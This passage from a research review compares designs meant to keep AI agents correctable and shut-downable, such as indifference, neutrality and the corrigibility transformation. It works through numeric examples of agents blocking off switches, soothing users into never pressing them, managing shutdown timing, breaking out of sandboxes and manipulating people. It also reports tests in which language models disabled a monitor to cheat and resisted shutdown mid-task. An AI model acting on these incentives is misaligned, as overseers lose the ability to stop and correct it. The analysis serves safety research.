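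The same remedy works for the user who may turn wary of her assistant before two periods of work. Under real-time reward, reassuring her was worth 19 and deferring was worth 10. Suppose the assistant instead scores the work by the preference she would have had if it had left her alone. If it reassures her, it always does the work, but in half of these cases she would have turned wary, which makes the work worth −20. Reassuring her is therefore worth (20 − 20)/2 − 1 = −1, while deferring is still worth 10 and blocking the switch is worth 0. These are the values for a user whose preference cannot change, so the assistant again has its original reason to defer.

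To calculate them, the assistant must know how the preference she would have had relates to the one she will act on. If it knows only that there is an even chance of wariness, it falls back on the natural-shifts objective, under which deferring was no better than blocking.

An assistant of this kind can follow a change of mind that would have happened anyway, but perhaps not one that results from using it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the harmless policy. Suppose a user asks her assistant to stop because it has begun to misfile her bills. She would not have complained if it had stayed idle, so an assistant that learns only from the complaints she would have made in that case learns nothing from her request.

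Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, designers would have to define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues study agents whose reward function is a program that people may correct while the agent is running. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the program. The agent can also step on squares that flip the two signs. An ordinary learning agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so it makes both signs positive and collects everything.

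Under *current-reward optimisation*, the agent scores all future states with its current reward function. It therefore gains nothing from a later function that assigns higher rewards, because those rewards do not count towards its current score. How it responds to an upcoming correction depends on whether its plans account for the correction changing its later choices.

Suppose a short route past the user leaves time to deliver eight objects, and a detour around her leaves time for six (these numbers are invented).

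| Route | Agent that foresees the change in its choices | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Past the user | Expects 8 diamonds: −8 | Expects 8 rocks: 8 |
| Detour | Expects 6 rocks: 6 | Expects 6 rocks: 6 |

The agent that foresees the change takes the detour and keeps its mistaken reward function. The other agent plans as if its current reward function will keep guiding its actions, so it takes the short route, the user corrects the function, and the agent delivers eight diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common learning algorithms may naturally behave like one agent or the other. Q-learning, for example, may ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, a similar method, may account for them.

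An agent that ignores future corrections when it plans can still follow any genuine change of mind once someone enters it, without knowing how preferences change. However, it does not seek corrections, so it would never visit the user if she stood away from the short route. It also does not prepare for corrections, so it might destroy diamonds that a later correction would make valuable. And it accepts accidental changes as readily as intended ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn what the user wants through an uninfluenceable process and plan for what it may learn, but ignore the possibility that someone will change the process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process.

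The proof that such an agent has no reason to interfere assumes that its reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. People don't fit this assumption because they act on their preferences directly, though it may hold for a program on a computer. An assistant that scores everything by its user's present trust still gains by blocking the off switch, as it did under initial reward, because the user may become wary and press it.

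### A filter for new lessons

Current-reward optimisation remained largely theoretical until Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a version in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When an experience brings a reward that differs from their agent's prediction, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies by its current estimates, and keeps the experience only if training on it does not lower the score.

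In a variant of rocks and diamonds, diamonds are the correct goal, but a switch makes each rock appear worth 10. An ordinary agent uses the switch and collects rocks. The filtering agent discards those experiences because learning from them would lead it to deliver fewer diamonds. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

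The filter depends on the agent starting with roughly the right values. The agent needs initial experience free of such exploits. Opryshko and colleagues varied the amount of this experience in one task, and an agent with none did no better than an ordinary one. They warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. If the agent had begun by valuing rocks, it would have rejected a user's correction towards diamonds, because the correction would have looked much like the misleading switch.

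Their guarantee has the same limit. If the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, it never rejects an experience that would improve its true performance, measured by a fixed standard, by more than $2\epsilon$. If a user's change of mind made the estimates wrong by 10, the agent could reject improvements of up to 20. The filter that protects the agent's values from a corrupted signal can also stop the person they are supposed to represent from updating them.

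### Rewarding an agent for accepting corrections

Designers could instead reward an agent for each correction it accepts, but this gives it a reason to provoke corrections. *Corrigibility Transformation* tested this in a grid where an agent picks fruit and receives a correction if it picks unripe fruit under supervision. When the reward for being corrected was large, the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for unripe fruit to pick under supervision.

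The transformation lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent one. The transformation then scores each action by how well it is expected to serve the original goal if the agent refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore acts as if it could always refuse, but accepts every correction that comes through the proper channel. It can adapt when people change their minds without knowing how preferences change.

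Whether the transformation also protects the user from influence depends on the original goal. With real-time reward, leaving her alone and refusing shutdown is worth 0, while reassuring her and refusing shutdown is worth 19. The transformed assistant therefore reassures her. It would accept a shutdown request, but she never makes one. If the original goal scores everything by her initial trust, leaving her alone is worth 20 and reassuring her is worth 19, so the transformed assistant leaves her alone and lets her switch it off if she becomes wary. Without the transformation, this goal favoured blocking the switch. However, the two values differ only by the penalty for reassuring her, so without that penalty the assistant would be indifferent between reassuring her and leaving her alone.

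A test on three language models changed only their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and the prompt included a warning that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models were told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When they were given the transformed version of the same goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated about as often, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place.

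### Leaving out effects that run through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's preferences are a natural example. Their design leaves out of the agent's calculation any benefit that comes from changing the delicate part. Let $Z$ be the person's preferences, $\bar a$ a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the preferences she would have after the default. The agent then picks the action $a$ that maximises

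$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

An agent can gain by controlling something only if a causal chain runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Replacing the preferences that $a$ would produce with $Z_{\bar a}$ breaks every such chain through $Z$. An agent following the best policy under this calculation therefore has no incentive to control $Z$.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is the delicate part, the path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant can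 follow a user's change of mind without having had a reason to cause it.

Designers need some estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three.

| Baseline | Preferences assumed in the calculation | What designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those she would develop under a trusted default policy | How she would respond to that policy, well enough to simulate it |
| State | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually change | The usual course of change |
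| Fixed | Those she has now | Her present preferences, and that they change little |

Experiments on the agent's behaviour generally cannot reveal these effects over more than one step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

The policy baseline gives these values for the user who may turn wary, if the default is to leave her alone. The counterfactual design differs because it uses the preference she would have had to score what actually happens, whereas the path-specific calculation also assumes that she would *act* on that preference.

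| Assistant's policy | Real-time reward | Counterfactual reward | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reassure her | 19 | −1 | 9 |

In the path-specific calculation, a user who would have turned wary still presses the switch even if the assistant reassures her, so reassurance achieves nothing and subtracts 1. With the fixed baseline, the assistant assumes that she will keep trusting it and never use the switch. Deferring and blocking are then both worth 20, so it has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working. Carey and Everitt find a similar problem when designers apply the method to the shutdown request instead of the user's preferences. The agent has no incentive to influence the request, but it also has no incentive to ensure that she is properly informed when she makes it.

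### Influence without an incentive

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A path-specific objective removes the paths that run through a person's preferences, so the agent cannot intentionally influence those preferences in this sense. The agent may still influence them as a side effect, which Carroll and colleagues deliberately include in their definition.

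Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a simulated recommender system that earns a reward for each click. Users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. An ordinary system gradually favours predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable. All three baselines slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. A system that recommends what people like shows them more of it, which in this simulation makes them like it more. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

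Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning undirected side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences in many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. The assumption seems more plausible for one recommender among many than for an assistant that someone consults all day.

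The example of the wary user shows how a side effect can influence whether an assistant is switched off. Suppose that a warm tone keeps her trusting, as reassurance did, but adds 1 to the value of the work instead of subtracting 1. Under the path-specific objective, a warm tone is worth 11 and a neutral one 10, so the assistant is warm to her and she never turns wary. The objective gives no credit for her trust, but she is no more likely to switch the assistant off than if it had set out to win her trust.

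The counterfactual design assigns the warm tone a value of 1 and rejects it because the tone leads to work that she would otherwise have refused. It would allow a change in her preferences that did not affect what happened. Constrained real-time reward would rule out both kinds of influence.

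## Making a system neutral about being shut down

The designs above all need an estimate of what a person wants or would have wanted. Other designs leave the system's goal as it is, even if it is mistaken, and change what the system gains or loses when someone switches it off. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that such methods work even when nobody fully understands what the agent's reward implies. Designers would not have to settle which of a person's changing wishes counts, but they would still have to make sure that the system has no reason to influence whether she wants to press the switch.

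### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Suppose a robot expects its task to be worth 10 if it keeps running, and its designers offer it a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is 4, the robot gains by preventing a press, and if it is 15, the robot gains by causing one. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough or high enough reward has these effects even when the robot is penalized for interfering. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until circumstances changed. For example, if the robot won a lottery and could do more with the money, it would again have a reason to stay on.

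Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's, adjusts the reward so that the balance holds. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for the normal task and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down properly. After an action $a$, the agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if someone does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

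The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from continuing, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown itself. After the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change $f(a)$, so it does best by following $U_S$ and shutting down. Before then, it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it picks the action that would have the highest expected task utility if nobody pressed it.

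Indifference helps in the example of the user who may become wary of her assistant. Under real-time reward, reassuring her was worth 19 and deferring only 10. An indifferent assistant with the same objective counts only the cases in which she doesn't shut it down. If it defers, those are the cases in which she still trusts it and values its work at 20, so deferring is worth 20. Reassuring her is still worth 19 and blocking the switch 0, so the assistant defers.

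The agent is also indifferent to whether the switch works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project is worth 100 if the machines ignore shutdown commands and 99 if the agent spends an hour making them obey, and that $U_S$ is 0 if everything stops after a press and −1,000 if the machines carry on. If the machines obey, the compensation is 99, and the agent expects 99 whether or not someone presses the switch. If they don't, the compensation is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the agent expects 100 either way. Because the compensation cancels the entire penalty, the agent does better by not spending the hour.

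An indifferent assistant likewise has no reason to keep its user informed. If it has a fault that harms her but not its task, it won't spend even a minute telling her.

A stranger problem comes from the assumption that nobody will press the button. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails, so the agent values watching the toss at 5. But the agent could first build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent, assuming no press, values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a fault the philosopher David Lewis found in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for.

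The same reasoning can apply to people. Suppose a user is equally likely to be delighted with her assistant, which makes its work worth 20, or lukewarm, which makes it worth 10, and that she will keep it on either way. Leaving her alone is worth 15. If the assistant can annoy a lukewarm user until she switches it off, only delighted users leave it on, so annoying lukewarm users is worth 20 minus any penalty for the annoyance. Soares and colleagues add that if people tended to press the button after what the agent considers good news, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency. Utility indifference therefore removes the incentive to make a press less likely overall, but leaves an incentive to influence when people press.

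Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning, which evaluates an act by what it would cause, might stop the agent managing the news. They think the agent's neglect of its shutdown machinery is harder to fix. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until the button is pressed cannot also give up some $U_N$ to keep itself stoppable. Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so accept bad gambles.

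### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Utility indifference needs an exact balance between shutting down and carrying on. Such a balance is rare because, by Thornley's second theorem, an agent that can rank every pair of options will usually prefer either the shorter run or the longer one, where a run lasts until the agent is shut down. Thornley proposes building agents that cannot rank every pair. They have preferences between many runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

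Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Lacking a preference is different from finding two options equally good. Suppose an ordinary agent finds a short run with 4 discoveries exactly as good as a long run with 10. If the long run improves to 11, the agent prefers the long run. Thornley's agent also prefers 11 discoveries to 10 in a long run, but it still has no preference between either long run and the short one.

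Together with some further conditions, this pattern implies what Thornley calls neutrality. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of run is, as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down. Suppose blocking the switch uses up time in which the agent could have made one discovery:

| Agent's choice | Short run | Long run | Chance of a long run |
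|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary agent values leaving the switch alone at 7 and blocking it at 8.4, so it blocks the switch. A neutral agent ignores the fact that blocking makes a long run more likely. It compares the two choices at each run length and finds that blocking is worse by 1 at both.

An agent that chooses at random between lengths does not resist shutdown at random here, because resisting and not resisting both leave some chance of each length, and the agent has a clear preference at each length. It could still choose at random if one of its options made a length impossible.

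To train this behaviour, designers reduce an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Suppose an agent plays two rounds, choosing one of two run lengths in each and doing as well as possible at that length. It earns 1 per round, but only 0.5 in the second if it repeats the first round's length. If it could remember the first round, it would switch lengths and earn 2. Since it cannot, it earns 1.5 by always choosing the same length and 1.75 on average by choosing at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) trained simple agents with this kind of reward in grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned both to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs.

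Two measures describe such an agent. If $\Pr(l)$ is the chance that it chooses a run of length $l$, and $C$ is the number of coins it collects, then

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l), \qquad \text{usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\text{most coins expected at length } l}$$

When a run can have two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as many coins as each run's length allows.

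Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to neural-network agents. With two standard training algorithms, these scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the models in a new setting, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report these changes:

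| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 to 0.30 | 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.00 |

This is a large improvement in a setting that the training did not cover. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence its shutdown, and these models still did so with an average probability of about a quarter. Their training had rewarded random choices, so perhaps they also chose at random here instead of reliably declining.

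### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer run would let them do more good. For example, suppose a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid, while a neutral agent does this only some of the time and otherwise collects what it can in two steps. If a short run could yield 1 coin and a long run 1,000, the conventional agent would collect 1,000 and the neutral agent about 500 on average, yet both would score 1 on usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he is jailed, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

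Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and Thorstad reads them as accepting some loss of competence for the sake of safety. Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defence, for agents whose designers have failed both to align them fully and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. On that view, whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the first two defences are to fail.

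The loss is also narrower than the example may suggest. A neutral agent that nobody shuts down can work for years and do as well as any other agent in that time. It does worse only when it could have kept itself running longer. Sometimes designers want to prevent an agent from doing that, but sometimes it would be harmless, as with the robot that protects itself from lightning. A neutral robot would not sacrifice anything to avoid the lightning.

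*Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that very unlikely cases can dominate a neutral agent's choices. Suppose such an agent always gives long runs a weight of 0.6 and short runs 0.4, and scores each length by the value it expects given that the run has that length. It has a 1% chance of winning a prize worth 10. If it doesn't interfere with its shutdown, the prize adds 0.1 to the expected value at either length. If it arranges to be shut down early whenever it fails to win, it has won in every long run, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent would therefore choose the plan, which shuts it down early 99% of the time. The same problem arose in the example of the coin and the mechanical arm, but this agent needs no compensating term.

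Neutrality does remove the assistant's reason to reassure its wary user. If it defers, a long run is worth 20, because only a user who trusts it lets it work, and a short one is worth 0. Reassuring her subtracts 1 from both. (This supposes that a small chance of shutdown remains even if it reassures her.)

Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, gets no such protection. Under real-time reward, influencing him yields more reward over any run of three or more steps, so a neutral recommender that gives little weight to shorter runs would still influence him, as would an indifferent one. Neither design rewards the recommender for keeping Bob from switching it off, but the influence still makes him less inclined to do so.

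### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson, who devised the corrigibility transformation, gives three reasons developers might need to change a system's goal. They may have specified it wrongly, the system may have generalised it badly from training, or their own preferences may have changed. Their preferences could change because the system is working well, for instance by helping moral philosophers make progress.

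The transformation, which lets an agent refuse any change of goal without penalty but gives it a small bonus for accepting, turns any original goal $G$ into a new one. The agent cares only about its reward at the current step, but that reward is the whole long-run value of its action under $G$, so it acts as well as before. Write $a_0$ for the version of an action that refuses changes, $a_1$ for the version that accepts them, $Q_G(s,a_0)$ for the long-run value of the refusing version in state $s$, and $\delta$ for the bonus. The new reward is then

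$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } i = 1\\ 0 & \text{if } i = 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent's task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch carries a penalty of 1, and a person will stop the agent if she can. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are these:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept a request to stop | 0 | **10.1** |
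| Unplug the switch and refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept a request to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if requests through the proper channel could not change its goal. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is always corrigible, provided that $G$ assigns no value to preventing changes for its own sake. The agent also scores as well on $G$ as one that pursues $G$ directly until a request arrives, assuming that the rest of the world does not treat agents differently because of their goals.

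An extension deals with the problem of the building-site software. It lets an agent refuse changes on behalf of every agent it creates, and heavily penalizes it for creating any that lack the same property. Designers then need to know which actions create such agents, which Hudson acknowledges may be difficult in practice.

One experiment tested whether an agent could tell proper shutdown commands from improper ones. To reach its goal in a grid, the agent had to cross tiles that might send either kind of command, and it could press buttons to disable the tiles. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the improper tile, as intended. Agents that received an extra reward for accepting shutdown, or that Hudson hard-coded to accept proper commands, almost never did this.

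The theorem does not rule out that a system will prevent a request when doing so carries no penalty. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel for requests takes effort. This is easier when the channel is a cable than when it is a conversation, because a system could prevent a request with a few soothing words, which take almost no effort. The transformation also adds no incentive to keep people informed, so any such incentive must come from the original goal.

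The wary user shows how the transformation differs from utility indifference. Both set the shutdown aside when they value a policy, but in different ways:

| Assistant's policy | Indifference: value if she does not press | Transformation: value if the assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 20 | 0 |
| Block the switch | 0 | 0 |
| Reassure her | 19 | 19 |

An indifferent assistant leaves out the cases in which the user becomes wary, because she would press the switch in those cases. The transformed assistant counts them at −20, because it evaluates them as if it refused her request and kept working for her. Under real-time reward, it therefore has a reason to reassure her, since reassurance prevents those cases.

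However, the transformed assistant does not manage the news. It gains nothing by annoying a lukewarm user until she switches it off, because it scores that plan as if it would keep working for her. The counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested to fix indifference therefore works here, but it brings back the incentive that indifference had removed.

### Instructions that outrank every task

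The transformation needs only a small bonus, because the agent scores its actions as if refusing were free. An agent that weighed obedience directly against its work would need a much larger one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* works out how large in its version of the assistance game. The human first tells the robot whether she wants it to shut down. The robot then has four moves:

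- do nothing, which leaves things as they are and follows her instruction
- block, which means carrying out some act and staying on
- cause, which means carrying out some act and shutting down
- defer, which means letting her choose among the other three

The robot should never block shutdown after the human has told it to shut down, and never cause a shutdown when she has told it to stay on. Its preferences about shutdown and about tasks should be independent of each other. Its utility is then the value of the task plus a bonus, $\gamma$, for following her instruction. If she changes her mind, the robot can therefore prefer shutdown at noon and staying on at one o'clock, without needing a model of how her preferences change.

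The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If it could gain at most 10 on one task, a bonus of 11 is enough. But if disobeying once lets it finish three such tasks, it could gain 30, so 11 is too small, and no finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot could not tell a plan that earns 3 on its tasks from a better one that earns 8.

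The solution is to give her instruction lexical priority, so that the robot compares options by task value only if they follow the instruction equally well. Ordinary numbers are "Archimedean", meaning that enough small gains add up to more than any large one. In this ranking, no amount of task value can make up for following the instruction less well, which explains the last part of the title.

Designers would have to build in this ranking, because a robot might not learn it from examples. If the examples recorded what people preferred but not what they had told the robot, the robot would learn to favour whichever option people preferred more often, shutdown or staying on.

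The incomplete preferences in the title are the human's, whereas those in Thornley's proposal are the agent's. Suppose a user cannot say whether a cheap holiday is better than a restful one. If the robot makes her choose, she may pick the cheap one on Monday and the restful one on Tuesday. She has made no mistake and her preferences have not changed, but the robot will conclude that she is unreliable. A robot that is certain of its own estimate never defers to someone unreliable, so forcing her to choose can undermine its reason to defer. Allowing her to answer "I can't compare them" restores the result that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives.

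Soares and colleagues warned against making an agent preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs", because it might spend valuable resources checking again and again that it could. Strictly ranking obedience above work creates this risk, since even a tiny gain in the chance of obeying outweighs any amount of work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* acknowledges a similar problem with rules such as "do not kill", which might lead a robot to refuse to drive because driving always carries some risk. It argues that an instruction to shut down is clearer, and that its consequences are manageable if people prepare for them, as when a pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot. The warning still applies, though, because even when it is clear what the person asked for, there is a small chance that the machinery will fail to carry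 it out.

The game also starts after she has given her instruction, so the ranking does nothing about a robot's reason to influence that instruction beforehand.

### Agents that want people to switch them off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown an AI system's only final goal. To get useful work from the system, designers would make shutdown hard to reach. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the system access in exchange for finished tasks. If the system learns to hack, it will crack the safe's codes and shut itself down, whereas another system might use the same skill to harm people.

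The goal of shutting down is easier to define than human flourishing, and designers could train it by rewarding a system whenever it shuts itself down. It is also less likely to lead to endless precautions. A system that has to make 1,000 paperclips may keep recounting them because it is never quite certain that it has succeeded, but one that has shut down cannot keep checking. Training could still go wrong if the system learns to value pressing its shutdown button for its own sake, because it might then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it.

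The main objection is that the system will manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose shutdown is worth 30 to the system, minus 1 for each day it waits. If its task takes ten days, finishing the task and then being shut down is worth 20. Producing images so disturbing that someone switches it off tomorrow would be worth 29.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that a failure of this kind ends in a shutdown, so people can redesign the system's surroundings and try again. For instance, designers could punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system with too little computing power to do anything without fully switching it off. If this lasts 15 days, the disturbing images are worth 30 − 16 = 14, and the system does better by finishing its task. Designers could also use such systems only during development and give the products they release other goals, although those products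 would not shut themselves down if they became dangerous.

The slow shutdown is effective against misbehaviour that people recognise, but an assistant could instead become a little duller every day until its user lost interest and switched it off. She would have no reason to punish it, and might believe that she had changed her mind on her own. The assistant still has an incentive to influence whether she wants to shut it down, but the incentive is now to make her want to.

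Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the system may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since removing it would make the system less likely to shut down. Developers who changed their minds about what the system should do could switch it off and build another, but they might not be able to correct the existing one.

### Safety valves

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the system the main goal of shutting itself down and a secondary goal of being helpful if it cannot. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but make the inner one weak enough that any system with worrying abilities can break out of it. They place a shutdown button between the two, so a dangerous system breaks out and switches itself off, while a system of modest ability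 cannot reach the button and is helpful instead.

Part of the appeal is that nobody has to want the shutdown. Conitzer notes that designs that leave the decision to people work only if those people judge well when a system should stop, and act on that judgement while they are still benefiting from the system. A valve that the system operates itself would work even if the system had thoroughly reassured its user.

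The system still communicates with people from inside the inner sandbox, so a system that could not break out might persuade someone to help it. Conitzer answers that the inner sandbox would then be too strong, and that designers should add an easier way out for any system that is good at manipulation. For example, the sandbox could open when the system solves puzzles about what other people are thinking.

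An informal theorem states what would have to be true for the valve to prevent dangerous systems altogether. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set such that:

1. any system with at least these weaker abilities can break out of the inner sandbox
2. developers will test a system whose abilities lie between the two sets before they try anything more powerful
3. that system will immediately break out and press the button
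4. developers will then stop building stronger systems

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because a less capable one will already have shut itself down and led developers to stop. Conitzer considers them strong and uses them to show how hard it is to make the idea foolproof. The second rules out sudden jumps in ability. The fourth depends on how people respond to a shutdown, and they might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People might also come to depend on a system that had never managed to break out, and it might then do so when they could least manage without it.

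Until a system reaches the button, the valve does not change the incentives its second goal creates. A recommender whose second goal is to keep Bob satisfied still has a reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. It can do this without unusual skill at manipulation, because it can learn what works from his clicks. If the puzzles were easy enough for such a recommender to solve, many harmless recommenders would solve them and shut down too, but harder puzzles would leave it running.

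## Evidence from present AI systems

The theory describes agents with explicitly stated objectives, but most present AI systems are large language models, and nobody can read an objective from a model's parameters. Researchers can only observe how models behave in particular tests, each of which covers one part of the theory. A model may ignore shutdown requests without being able to change people's minds, or the reverse.

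### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown, according to the coffee argument. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in an experiment that Thorstad reviews. Each model worked through a list of maths problems until it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

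Clearer instructions reduced these rates. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad points out that the remaining resistance came largely from one of thirteen models, in a single task where it harmed nobody.

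Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five versions of the situation, with 1,000 runs of each:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
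| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. (A perfect record over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

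Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. In 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A commenter on the post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed its reason to avoid shutdown.

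The two readings differ less than they seem to. The coffee robot has no drive to survive either, and it has no reason to resist shutdown once the coffee is delivered. One would expect these results from a model with some reason to finish its task and a stronger reason to follow a clear instruction. They also fit Thorstad's argument that a request can change what an agent prefers to do. They do not show how a model would behave if training had given it a goal that it valued more than its instructions.

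### Requests during software work

A maths quiz with a sudden shutdown notice looks like a puzzle, so *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary setting, inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work. The recordings covered 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real developers. Each recording was tested with six wordings of the request, at ten points, on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

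Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developer sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without any way to check the signature. The failure rates on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
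| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
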